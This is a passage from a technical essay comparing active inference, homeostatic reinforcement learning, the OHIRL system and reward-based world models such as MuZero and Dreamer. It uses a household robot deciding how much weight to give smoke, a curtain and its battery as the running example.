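A designer who has already chosen a reward r(o) for each observation can convert it into a prior preference:

p*(o) = exp(r(o)) / Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of exp(r(o)) over all observations, makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking the logarithm gives ln p*(o) = r(o) − ln Z, which is the reward minus a constant. Suppose the smoke gauge has only three possible readings.

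| Smoke reading | Reward r | Preference p* | ln p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.731 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.269 | −1.31 |
| 50 | −10 | 0.00003 | −10.31 |

The values of ln p* differ by the same amounts as the rewards, so the preference term of G ranks actions exactly as their expected reward would. Sweeney and colleagues make the conversion in the other direction, defining an observation's utility as ln p*(o). They describe the preference distribution as fixed and exogenous, meaning it comes from outside the calculation. The judgement that smoke is bad is now expressed as a probability instead of a reward, but the robot still did not get it from its sensor readings.

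Supporters of active inference have two reasonable replies. One is that the preferences have a natural origin in animals. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversion to dehydration as an example of a prior belief that natural selection can build in. The other is that the theory covers exploration and reward with one formula. In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013) derive both expected utility and exploration bonuses from the belief that actions will bring attainable states closer to desired ones. A designer then doesn't have to add curiosity separately, but still has to specify the desired states.

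The scale of the rewards also matters more here. Doubling every reward does not change which actions are best for an agent that only maximizes reward, but in active inference it doubles the weight of preferences relative to information. The designer therefore has to decide how much information justifies a given amount of smoke.

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum identify a related dilemma for predictive processing, the wider family of theories in which the brain works by predicting its input. The theory looks much like reinforcement learning or Bayesian decision theory if it separates beliefs from desires, but if it does without desires, it needs fewer concepts and has trouble fully explaining agency.

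### Precision weighting

Predictive processing explains attention by how much weight the brain gives each prediction error. The weight depends on precision, the inverse of variance, so errors from reliable sources count for more. *Consciousness in active inference* compares this weighting to turning up the gain on a signal and notes that researchers often equate optimizing the weights with attention.

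Suppose the robot estimates the smoke level at 2, with a variance of 1, and the gauge reads 3. If the gauge has a variance of 0.25, its precision is 4, and the robot's new estimate is (1 × 2 + 4 × 3) / 5 = 2.8. If the gauge is unreliable, with a variance of 4, its precision is 0.25 and the estimate moves only to 2.2.

Precision also makes errors from different sensors comparable. Suppose that at night the robot's smoke predictions are typically off by 0.1 points and its predictions of the curtain's position by 10 centimetres. Tonight they are off by 1 point and 10 centimetres. Dividing each error by its typical size and squaring the result gives 100 for the smoke and 1 for the curtain. These values do not depend on the units, because recording smoke in thousandths of a point, for example, would make both the error and its typical size 1,000 times larger.

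But precision measures reliability, not importance. If a television's standby light has never flickered, a slight dimming could score far above 100. A smoke gauge that often gives false alarms would score low even during a fire. The robot also has to estimate each precision from experience, and it has little experience of rare events.

A large error can still lead the agent to investigate. According to *The predictive processing embodied in brain conditions*, when the brain can't readily resolve a mismatch, it looks for more evidence by shifting attention, turning towards the source or exploring.

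### Can prediction settle what is relevant?

Some philosophers think that predictive processing can solve the frame problem, the question of how an agent can act on what is relevant without first examining everything that is irrelevant. They start from prior probabilities, which already reflect much of the context. A robot that expects some smoke at breakfast can ignore it then and notice it at three in the morning. Priors alone are not enough, so the agent also uses prediction errors and their precision to pick out the departures that deserve attention. It then uses active inference to select actions by their expected consequences.

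*What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that this account and earlier ones based on active inference fail to explain how agents find what is relevant, and that no other framework in cognitive science has succeeded either. In *Framing the Predictive Mind*, Reynolds (2024) applies Hubert Dreyfus's old criticism of artificial intelligence to predictive processing, and argues that some parts of the frame problem seem more serious for it than for other computational views of the mind.

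Expected free energy can only compare possibilities that are already in the model. In the choice between the dark and the lit room, the calculation compared three pictures, two positions of the cat and two actions because somebody had chosen them in advance. It could not have accounted for a smouldering lamp cable, because the model contained no cable. A richer model could include one, but the robot would then need a way to avoid evaluating every other object in the house. Learned priors can narrow the search considerably, so predictive processing may well explain part of how agents find what is relevant.

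### The argument from life

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that no algorithm could fully solve this problem and that every organism does, even a bacterium. By relevance realization they mean picking out what matters in a situation and so turning an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Organisms live in a "large world" with an indefinite number of features that might matter. Algorithms work in a "small world" whose categories somebody has defined in advance.
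2. Nothing can be relevant to a being for which nothing is good or bad, so relevance requires goals.
3. An organism has goals of its own because it must constantly rebuild itself or die. A machine's purpose comes from outside.
4. Nobody can list in advance everything that may become relevant, and these things share no common property. Treating the search for them as an optimization problem leads to a regress, because each problem needs a search space and finding that space is another problem.

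They conclude that relevance realization is not an algorithmic process, although algorithms can imitate parts of it. They compare this to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that a sufficiently complex formal system cannot prove some true statements.

The premises about goals are the most convincing. Jaeger and colleagues point out that assigning precision weights presupposes goals, and in active inference the robot's prior preference comes from outside. Rafiee and Sutton describe how an organism's need to maintain itself could supply the missing standard. Everything resembles everything else in countless ways, and the organism's needs determine which similarities count. Those needs would also supply the unequal weights that the ugly duckling theorem requires.

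The step from self-maintenance to non-computability is much weaker. An organism that has to keep itself alive has something at stake, but that does not make its processes impossible to compute. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the barrier partly to circular organization, in which each process in a cell helps produce others and depends on others. Programs routinely compute circular dependence, for example by simulating predators and prey whose numbers affect each other. The argument therefore has to rely on the claim that nobody can list in advance what will matter. That claim is about the complexity of the world, and it applies to any finite being, whether or not it maintains itself.

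The regress also threatens organisms, since an animal that had to choose a search space before every choice would never act. Jaeger and colleagues answer that organisms do not escape the regress by inference. A machine doesn't have to either, because a reflex that turns the robot towards any rise in smoke stops the regress immediately. Somebody has to program that reflex in advance, as Jaeger and colleagues could object, but evolution builds similar assumptions into animals. For example, Friston, Thornton and Clark say that light receptors' sensitivity to certain wavelengths reflects prior assumptions about the light around the animal.

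Gödel's theorems limit what a consistent formal system can prove, but they don't show that living things can do better or that a computer cannot reproduce what a cell does. At most, an analogy with them suggests that no single theory can specify what is relevant in every situation. Organisms also fail to identify what is relevant in some situations, as when a moth circles a lamp.

A good imitation of relevance realization may be enough for a household. If a robot can wake the family before a fire spreads, it doesn't matter to them whether the robot has anything of its own at stake. Language models already handle many loosely worded requests, although they rely on categories drawn from human writing.

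### Combining the two traditions

The argument from life draws on enactive cognitive science, which traces meaning to an organism's efforts to keep itself going. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, try to combine this tradition with active inference. They start from two requirements for an artificial agent to have its own point of view. One is autonomy, which means that the agent's processes depend on one another to continue. The other is adaptivity, the ability to steer away from situations that threaten this organization.

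A robot that physically builds and repairs itself is hard to make, so Kiverstein and colleagues favour an older suggestion of giving robots self-sustaining patterns of sensing and acting, much like habits. Such a robot would have something of its own to maintain, and they propose modelling it mathematically with active inference.

They acknowledge that minimizing free energy is not enough to make something an agent, since the same mathematics can describe two swinging pendulums as inferring each other's hidden states. They call this "mere" active inference and reserve "adaptive" active inference for systems that select actions according to the expected free energy of their future states. Their example is a simulation by Tschantz and colleagues in which an artificial bacterium learned to navigate by chemical signals this way.

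Critics within the enactive tradition have raised two technical objections. One group argues that living things keep changing into qualitatively new forms, as in metamorphosis, while a system that returns to a steady state loses its history. Aguilera and colleagues argue that the mathematics applies only when agent and environment influence each other symmetrically, whereas an agent must itself be able to regulate that relationship. Kiverstein and colleagues respond that some systems never settle into one state and so could retain a history, but they say nobody has yet built the formal models to show this.

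The simulated bacterium weakens the claim that algorithms can't capture this kind of behaviour, but it does not show that the program had goals of its own. Even a robot with its own goals might not share the family's goals.

### How active inference ranks the five changes

Suppose the smoke reading rises at night, and the robot gives a fire a probability of 5 per cent. The curtain moves at the same moment, and the cause is equally likely to be the draught or the cat. The robot has time to check either the kitchen or the curtain, but not both. Looking behind the curtain gives 0.69 nats of expected information, but looking in the kitchen gives only 0.20, because the robot is already fairly sure there is no fire. With a flat preference, it checks the curtain.

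A preference for clear air can change the decision. Suppose that if the robot finds a fire, it raises the alarm and somebody puts the fire out, but if it misses one, the smoke reading reaches 50. A robot that checks the curtain still learns whether there is a fire, but later, so it also gains the 0.20 nats. In this table, a higher score is better.

| Plan | Information | Score if a reading of 50 costs 10 | Score if it costs 20 |
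|---|---|---|---|
| Check the kitchen | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Check the curtain | 0.69 + 0.20 = 0.89 | 0.89 − 0.50 = 0.39 | 0.89 − 1.00 = −0.11 |

With the penalty of 10 used in the reward table, the robot looks for the cat even though the house may be on fire. It checks the kitchen only if the penalty is above about 14. The designer has to get both the direction and the strength of the preference right.

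The ranking of the five changes also depends on which part of the theory is used to rank them. The last column assumes that the designer prefers clear air strongly enough and also prefers a charged battery.

| Change | Precision-weighted error | Information from investigating | With strong preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtain moves | Low: the model expects irregular movement | High if it might be the cat | Middle |
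| Radio hisses | High at first | Low once the robot knows the station is lost | Low |
| Battery falls from 20 to 19 | Near zero | Near zero | Middle, rising as the charge runs down |
| Smoke reading rises from 2 to 3 | High at night, low at breakfast | Low, since a fire is unlikely | Highest at night |
| Lamp comes on at the robot's press | High for the first few presses | High until the robot knows what the switch does | Low once it knows |

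The designer could let the robot learn these preferences from what it usually observes instead of writing them. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* allows experience to shape prior beliefs in this way. But a robot that spent its first year with a heavy smoker could come to expect a smoke reading of 3. It would then find clear air surprising and have a reason to close the window.

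## Learning good and bad from sensor readings alone

A robot that learned its preferences in a smoker's house could come to prefer smoke. Animals are partly protected from this because they also sense the state of their own bodies, and evolution has set what that state should be. Homeostatic reinforcement learning builds a reward from such internal readings and their ideal values. A newer system, OHIRL, removes the ideal values and tries to learn good and bad from how prediction errors develop.

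### Reward as distance from a set point

Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned it into a reward. Each regulated quantity hᵢ has an ideal value hᵢ*, its set point. The drive D measures how far the body is from all its set points together:

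D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for any event is the drive before it minus the drive after it. Food therefore rewards a hungry animal and punishes an overfed one.

Suppose the household robot regulates only its battery charge, with a set point of 100 per cent, and its designer picks n = 4 and m = 2. The drive is then the squared distance from 100. When the charge falls from 20 to 19, the reward is 80² − 81² = −161. A fall from 90 to 89 gives 10² − 11² = −21, so the same loss of charge is penalised nearly eight times as much when the battery is low. With n = m, both falls would give a reward of −1. Keramati and Gutkin set n above m and m above 1 to match animal behaviour, such as rats working harder for food when they are hungrier.

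These exponents also make needs compete, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. If the robot also regulates smoke, with a set point of 2, a rise in smoke from 2 to 3 brings a penalty of 1 when the battery is full. With the battery at 20 per cent, the penalty is √(80⁴ + 1) − 80², or about 0.00008, so a robot short of charge would barely register the smoke.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximizing this reward is equivalent to minimizing deviations from the set points if the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose the drive starts at 10 and reaches 0 in two steps, passing through either 5 or 20. Without discounting, both routes earn 10, so the agent has no reason to avoid the more dangerous route through 20. If discounting reduces the second reward to 90 per cent of its value, the route through 5 earns 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 and the route through 20 earns −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8. Discounting still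 allows some detours. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of fever, which moves temperature away from its set point but helps the body defeat an infection.

An agent of this kind can also learn to avoid fatal states without visiting them. In one simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time. Over a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the set point, because each step outwards brought a punishment. But in a house fire, the smoke reading can jump from 3 to 50 before the robot has learned anything from the readings in between.

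Yoshida and colleagues present homeostatic reinforcement learning as a way for robots to learn without a reward defined outside their bodies. An engineer would still have to choose the robot's set points and exponents, which Keramati and Gutkin treat as free parameters of evolution. The theory also covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated quantity. Keramati and Gutkin list social rewards as an open problem, and a family's safety raises the same problem because it isn't part of the robot's body either.

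Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, looks for a reference point that no modeller has to choose, and proposes the state in which a system's actions no longer respond to anything, which is roughly death. In this account, a system feels good or bad according to how fast its internal signals move it away from that state or towards it. In a simulated body, blocking the signal of the energy reserve removed the bad feeling, although the reserve ran down exactly as before. By this standard, what happens to its battery would matter to the robot, but what happens to the family would not. The standard can also go wrong for the body itself. When the simulated body learned to maximize its own responsiveness, it became a "wirehead", a system that pursues its own signal of success instead of what the signal stands for.

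### An agent with no reward channel

OHIRL has no set points. Li (2026), in *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards*, gives the agent a packet of readings at each step, which may include pain, energy and tissue damage. To the agent these are numbers like any others. It learns in five steps:

1. A predictor learns to forecast the next packet from the current packet and the agent's action.
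2. Subtracting the forecast from the actual packet gives the residual, a signed error for every channel. A separate network learns how residuals usually develop.
3. After several steps, a fixed formula, the evaluator, converts the sizes of the residuals into a single score.
4. A value network learns to predict this score from the readings and the action.
5. A policy learns to select actions by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the value network supplying the reward.

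The evaluator can score an action only after its consequences have arrived, so the agent has to choose using the value network's estimate. Every part of the system learns except the evaluator. If n₁ is the size of the first residual after the action and n_K the size of the last, its formula is

C = 1.35(n₁ − n_K) − 0.38 · mean(n₂, …, n_K) − 0.75 · max(0, n_K − n₁)

The first part of the score rewards errors that shrink, the second penalizes errors that last, and the third adds a penalty if they grow. For residuals of 2, 1 and 0.5, the score is 1.35 × 1.5 − 0.38 × 0.75 = 1.74. For the same residuals in the opposite order, it is −2.025 − 0.57 − 1.125 = −3.72, so the penalty when errors grow is more than twice the reward when they shrink by the same amount.

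Li then subtracts the score for doing nothing from the same starting point. Suppose the robot opens a window and its errors go 2, 1, 0.5, while waiting would have left them at 2, 2, 2. Opening the window scores 1.74 and waiting scores −0.76, so the value of opening the window is 1.74 − (−0.76) = 2.50.

### Medicine, chili and an anesthetic

In Li's main simulation, the agent sees a pattern of four squares, each on or off, and can take medicine, eat chili or take an anesthetic. Medicine helps if exactly one of the top-left and bottom-right squares is on, and otherwise it is poison. Whether chili helps or harms depends in the same way on the other two squares. The packet also includes a "cognitive error" channel.

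| Action | Immediate change in pain | Immediate change in cognitive error | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, helpful pattern | +0.227 | +0.090 | +0.865 |
| Medicine, harmful pattern | +0.227 | +0.090 | −1.612 |
| Chili, helpful pattern | +0.207 | +0.030 | +0.345 |
| Chili, harmful pattern | +0.207 | +0.030 | −1.363 |
| Anesthetic | −0.320 | −0.350 | −0.911 |

A rule that only counts pain as bad could not produce these values. Medicine hurts equally in both patterns, and the anesthetic relieves pain but gets a negative value because of what follows. When all its parts learned together, OHIRL chose the best action 97.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for an agent with no reward and 0.6 per cent for one rewarded for prediction error. An agent rewarded for lowering cognitive error took the anesthetic in every run.

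A stricter test used the formula for C to compute the value network's targets directly from the predictor's errors. OHIRL still chose the best action 89.7 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for prediction-error reward.

In that test, the evaluator received only the sizes of the errors. Poison could score badly only if it led to errors that lasted or grew, so harm had to cause unpredictability in the simulated world. Li put the rule about medicine in that world, not in the evaluator. Game designers similarly helped curious agents learn to play Breakout by making progress look new.

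### Balancing a pole and driving a taxi

Li also tested OHIRL on two public environments whose rewards the agents never received. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In a standard version, documented in Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the agent scores one point per step, up to 500, until the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track. In Taxi, the agent drives a passenger across a small grid. Gymnasium's *Taxi* lists 20 points for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off and −1 for any other step, with a limit of 200 steps. The table gives average scores over 30 runs.

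| Training signal | CartPole | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| OHIRL | 243.2 | 7.19 |
| Prediction error | 80.8 | −1,263 |
| Random network distillation | 62.0 | −1,283 |
| None | 9.3 | −772 |

A Taxi score of 7.19 corresponds to a delivery in about 14 steps. A score of −1,263 means an agent used up its 200 steps and spent about 118 of them on illegal pickups and drop-offs. The agent without any reward made about 64 illegal attempts, roughly as many as it would by choosing randomly among the six actions.

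CartPole suits OHIRL unusually well because its hidden goal is to keep a pole steady, and the evaluator rewards a return to steady, predictable sensor readings. Even a simpler preference for predictability works on such tasks. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents only for reaching unsurprising states, and the agents learned to keep a simulated humanoid from falling and to play Tetris.

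The same preference fails when success requires exploration. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) compared agents that minimized surprise with agents that maximized it. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, the minimizing agent caught them, which made the scene more predictable, while the maximizing agent avoided them. In a motionless maze, the maximizing agent found the goal and the minimizing agent stood still. OHIRL rewards reducing error rather than keeping it low, so it might do better in the maze, but CartPole can't test this.

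OHIRL's success in Taxi is more impressive but harder to explain, because the task is less obviously about stability. Each attempt starts from a random position, but every action then has a fixed result, so a fully trained predictor would make no errors and the evaluator would score every action zero. The useful signal must come from errors that remain during learning or from how Li represents the readings. Li lets the agents use facts decoded from their observations, and each Taxi observation encodes the passenger's location and destination.

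In both environments, the agent is also told when an attempt ends. An attempt ends early in CartPole only when the agent fails, and in Taxi only when it makes a delivery. Burda and colleagues withheld this signal from their curious agents, and *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) found that such endings carry information about the task even when the reward is hidden. OHIRL's rivals had the same signal, so it can't explain the whole gap between them and OHIRL, but a test without it would be more convincing.

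OHIRL did worse on a harder test, in which images of handwritten digits provided the context and five artificial rules determined the consequences. It chose the best action 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for learning progress and 11.9 per cent for prediction error. The rules included bad states that were stable and produced few surprises.

### What reversing the sign shows

Li checked whether the results depend on the exact coefficients 1.35, 0.38 and 0.75 by trying three other sets, one of them random, that kept the direction of each part of the formula. The best action was the same as with the original coefficients in 92.5, 93.5 and 92.2 per cent of cases. Reversing the sign of the whole formula reduced this agreement to zero.

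The first result is informative because it means nobody has to tune the coefficients carefully. The second follows from arithmetic, since reversing every score turns the highest into the lowest. Both measure agreement with Li's own evaluator, not with an independent standard of good and bad.

The agent's values therefore depend on one built-in judgement, that recovery is good and persisting error is bad. The agent can't learn this judgement from its readings, since an agent with the reversed formula would receive the same packets and learn to prefer the poison. In a separate experiment, replacing the evaluator's scores with prediction error as the value network's target cut the share of best actions from 68.8 to 41.3 per cent. Li acknowledges the reliance on a built-in evaluator, describing the claim as "absence of environment reward, not absence of internal evaluation".

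### Where the judgement misleads

In a living room, the evaluator's scores would often differ from the family's judgments. The residuals in this table are invented, but the scores follow from Li's formula.

| Event | Residuals | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke from burnt toast clears | 2, 1, 0.5 | 1.74 |
| An unfamiliar fire spreads | 0.5, 1, 2 | −3.72 |
| A grandmother moves in | 1, 1.2, 1.1 | −0.65 |
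| A pipe keeps soaking the same wall | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.04 |
| The robot drops a tray | 2, 1, 0.5 | 1.74 |

The grandmother is a welcome permanent change, but the robot's prediction errors persist until it learns her habits. A longer window would help if the predictor adapted within it. The leaking pipe, by contrast, is harmful but scores close to zero because the robot has learned to predict exactly how the damp spreads.

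An earlier theory has the same gap. *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013) defines an emotion's valence as positive when free energy is falling, negative when it is rising, and neutral when it is constant, whether high or low. Li's second term improves on this by penalizing errors that stay high, so a robot using OHIRL has a reason to avoid endless radio static. But the term still gives the robot no reason to fix a harm it can already predict.

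The tray example shows a different weakness in the evaluator. It starts counting at the first error after the action, so it penalizes the robot only for how long its prediction errors stay high, not for the crash itself. If doing nothing would have left the errors at 0.1, dropping the tray earns a reward of 1.78. The reward fades once the robot can predict the crash, which would encourage it to drop other things.

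### Compared with doing nothing

Subtracting the score for inaction shifts every action's score by the same amount, so the best action at a given moment stays the same, but it can change how situations compare over time. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a driver who does nothing on a highway will usually crash. If inaction scores −3.72 there, a clumsy swerve that scores −1 earns a reward of 2.72. An agent that adds up such rewards could gain by getting into situations where inaction would be disastrous.

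The comparison also requires an action that counts as doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) assumes a special action equivalent to switching the agent off for one step. CartPole has no such action, since the agent must push the cart left or right. Taxi has none by design either, although driving into a wall changes nothing.

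Finally, the agent needs to know what would have happened if it had acted differently. A simulator can run both versions from the same point, but a household robot can't both open the window and leave it shut. Li allows a model to predict the version that didn't happen. But a residual is the difference between a forecast and an observation, and there are no observations of that version, so the robot would have to forecast its own errors. It would also have to look far enough ahead to catch delayed effects. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks only later, so comparing the two versions right away misses the damage.

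### How these methods rank the five changes

For the homeostatic reward, the battery and smoke have the set points used above, and the battery is at 20 per cent. The OHIRL column shows the score before OHIRL subtracts the result of doing nothing.

| Change | Homeostatic reward | OHIRL's evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Curtain moves | 0 | Negative while the draught is irregular |
| Radio hisses | 0 | Negative for as long as it hisses |
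| Battery falls from 20 to 19 | −161 | Near zero |
| Smoke reading rises from 2 to 3 | −0.00008 | Near zero, as one gauge among a million readings |
| Lamp comes on at the robot's press | 0 | Positive for the first few presses, then near zero |

The homeostatic robot heads for its dock, and OHIRL learns to avoid the radio. Neither gives the smoke much weight. A designer could correct the homeostatic reward by counting each point of smoke as 100 points of battery, which would raise the smoke penalty to about 5,473, compared with 161 for the battery. Somebody who knows what smoke can lead to would have to supply that factor of 100.

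## Value functions learned from a reward signal

If a robot loses points whenever fire damages the house, it can learn how much smoke matters. Its designer only has to judge that damage is bad and express this as a reward, although that judgement still has to come from a person, evolution or an automated search. The reward can be zero on almost every day of the robot's life, but reinforcement learning turns it into a value function that also covers situations in which no reward arrives.

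### How importance spreads backwards

Temporal-difference learning corrects the value of a situation as soon as the agent reaches the next one, without waiting to see how things end. If the agent moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r, the temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the old estimate, and r + γV(s′) is a newer one that includes a step of real experience. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The agent adds a fraction α of the error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), to V(s). Researchers call this bootstrapping because V(s′) is itself an estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines a bootstrap as a value estimate that stands in for rewards beyond the point where a simulation stops.

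Suppose the smoke reading at night rises to 3, then 20, then 50, and then flames do damage worth −100 points. All values start at zero, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5.

| | Value of reading 3 | Value of reading 20 | Value of reading 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first fire | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| After the second | 0 | −22.5 | −75 |
| After the third | −10.1 | −45 | −87.5 |
| After very many | −81 | −90 | −100 |

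In the first fire, only the last step produces an error, −100 + 0 − 0 = −100. Half of this error is added to the value of reading 50, which becomes −50. In the second fire, the step from 20 to 50 still brings no reward, but it leads to a reading that now has a negative value. The error is 0 + 0.9 × (−50) − 0 = −45, so reading 20 gets a value of −22.5. In the third fire, reading 3 also gets a negative value.

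The last row assumes that a reading of 3 always ends in a fire. If the smoke clears on 19 nights out of 20, the value of reading 3 averages 0.05 × 0.9 × (−90) = −4.05. If only one breakfast in 10,000 ends in a fire, the same reading at breakfast is worth about −0.008. The robot therefore learns to give smoke 500 times more weight at night, if its description of the situation includes the time of day. Radio static never becomes predictable, but it leads to no damage, so its value stays near zero.

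### Before the first reward

Until the first fire, every reward and every value is zero, so every error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. Smoke therefore has the same value as the curtain. The robot would have to experience a fire to learn a different value for smoke, and it may not survive.

Games such as Montezuma's Revenge show the same problem. If the first point requires 20 correct choices in a row, each from three options, an agent that chooses at random will get it about once in 3.5 billion attempts. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports agents that never scored in Freeway, which gives no reward until the player has crossed a road full of traffic.

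Designers can add a curiosity reward to help the agent reach its first reward, as Pathak and colleagues did in their Doom maze. They can also let the robot burn down simulated houses, or penalize it for scorch marks, which are more common than fires and do much less damage. A penalty for scorch marks works only if the designer already knows that scorch marks and fires have similar causes.

### MuZero

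A robot with a world model can practise without waiting for more fires, but the model needs something to aim at. A model that tries to predict every sensor reading will spend most of its effort on the curtain. MuZero, a system that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, predicts only what it needs for planning:

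1. A representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
3. A prediction function estimates the value of each hidden state and a policy, the probability of choosing each action there.
4. A search tries out many sequences of actions inside the model, and the agent favours the first moves that the search explored most.

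During training, the model runs five steps ahead along a recorded sequence of actions, and the training process compares its predictions with what happened. The loss, which training tries to minimize, is

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

The sum covers the starting point and the five steps, and the last term discourages large network weights θ. The policy should match the result of the search. For Atari games, the value should match several real rewards plus a discounted estimate of the rewards after them, which extends temporal-difference learning from one step to several.

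Nothing in the loss compares the hidden state with the image, so the model can discard any information that doesn't help with the three predictions. Schrittwieser and colleagues call a model value equivalent if every path through it earns the same total reward as the corresponding path through the real environment. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) states more broadly that a model need only be correct about the quantities that planning uses.

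For the household robot, two situations that differ only in the position of the curtain have the same future reward, so a value-equivalent model can merge them. It must distinguish smoke readings of 2 and 3 at night, because their values differ. This amounts to choosing future reward as the variable Y in the information bottleneck. Using future reward also improves on filters that keep only what the robot controls, since those would drop smoke from a faulty socket.

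MuZero learned Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules, at chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its median score on 57 Atari games was 2,041 per cent, where 100 per cent is the human level, compared with 1,921 per cent for the best earlier system.

### The missing ball

Many other agents learn their world model by reconstructing images. The survey traces this approach to a 2018 system by Ha and Schmidhuber, which trained an image encoder, a forecaster and a controller separately. Dreamer, a later family of agents, trains the encoder and the forecaster together.

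Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, point out that large backgrounds dominate the error in a model trained to reproduce images, so the model neglects small objects that the task depends on. A ball that covers 4 pixels of a 64 × 64 image makes up about 0.1 per cent of it, so a model can leave the ball out and still reproduce the image almost perfectly. *Drama* (2024) describes a small world model whose imagined frames of Breakout often lacked the ball, and the agent played badly. A larger version usually kept the ball. The small version also kept it in Pong, which has no coloured bricks to reproduce.

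Lu and colleagues tested five such agents on Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. They froze each agent's finished world model and trained a new agent entirely inside it. In a separate experiment, they trained new world models on 100,000 recorded steps, some with an extra penalty for errors in the region of the ball and some without, and then trained agents inside these models.

| World model | Original agent | New agent inside the frozen model | Separate test: ordinary training | Separate test: extra weight on the ball |
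|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

In the frozen models, balls vanished, reversed direction in mid-air or bounced off nothing. The extra weight helped four of the five models but not STORM, whose main fault was responding wrongly to the player's actions. To apply the weight, someone had to know that the ball mattered and mark where it was.

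The original agents played well despite these faults. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can still be useful near the situations its agent currently meets, because training keeps correcting it with new data from the real game. When they froze the models partway through training, some agents got worse and others did not, so this correction explains only part of why the agents played well.

Reward alone may not be enough to replace image reconstruction, because one reward per step, usually zero, is a weak signal for learning to see. R2-Dreamer replaces reconstruction with a loss that trains the model to predict a compact code for the image from its internal state, and that discourages redundancy between parts of that state. It did much better than its rivals on five control tasks in which Morihira and colleagues had shrunk the important objects, in one case a ball to a twelfth of its usual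 size. But a version of Dreamer with no visual objective, which learned mainly from rewards and its own dynamics, did poorly on ordinary tasks. Hauri and Zenke (2026) similarly report in *Dreamer-CDP* that earlier models without reconstruction did worse than Dreamer in the survival game Crafter. Their own model matched Dreamer by learning to predict its internal representations.

### New policies and new goals

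*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined MuZero's trained model on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. The model's reward predictions were accurate for a step or two, but the errors grew as it predicted further ahead. The errors were also larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

MuZero's learned policy normally steers the search towards familiar actions. When He and colleagues removed the policy's guidance and estimated outcomes from random continuations inside the model, planning failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. The same search could find good actions with a perfect model, so MuZero's learned model was far from value equivalent in general. The policy helped by keeping the search where the model was accurate. The household robot might similarly predict the results of its usual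 evening round well, but misjudge a plan to carry a smouldering cushion outside.

A model trained on many goals can do better. Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, used recordings with no rewards and treated any later moment in a recording as a possible goal. If the goal is d steps away and each step costs one point, the target value is

−(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵈ⁻¹)

For a goal three steps away and γ = 0.9, this is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71. The number can be calculated directly from the recording, so training needs no bootstrapping. The world model learns only to predict these values.

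On 17 datasets of movement and manipulation tasks, Hu and Xu's agent reached its goals 63.2 per cent of the time, compared with 32.9 per cent for the strongest comparable method without a world model. On 13 datasets of images, the figures were 37.6 and 27.5 per cent. The agent's world model predicted its own next internal state with an error orders of magnitude larger than that of a model trained to make this prediction, but reducing this error lowered the agent's success rate.

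This result is compatible with MuZero's failures because Hu and Xu's planner searches among actions similar to those in the recordings, where its values are most reliable, and training on many goals keeps more of the world relevant. A person still has to tell the agent which goal to reach.

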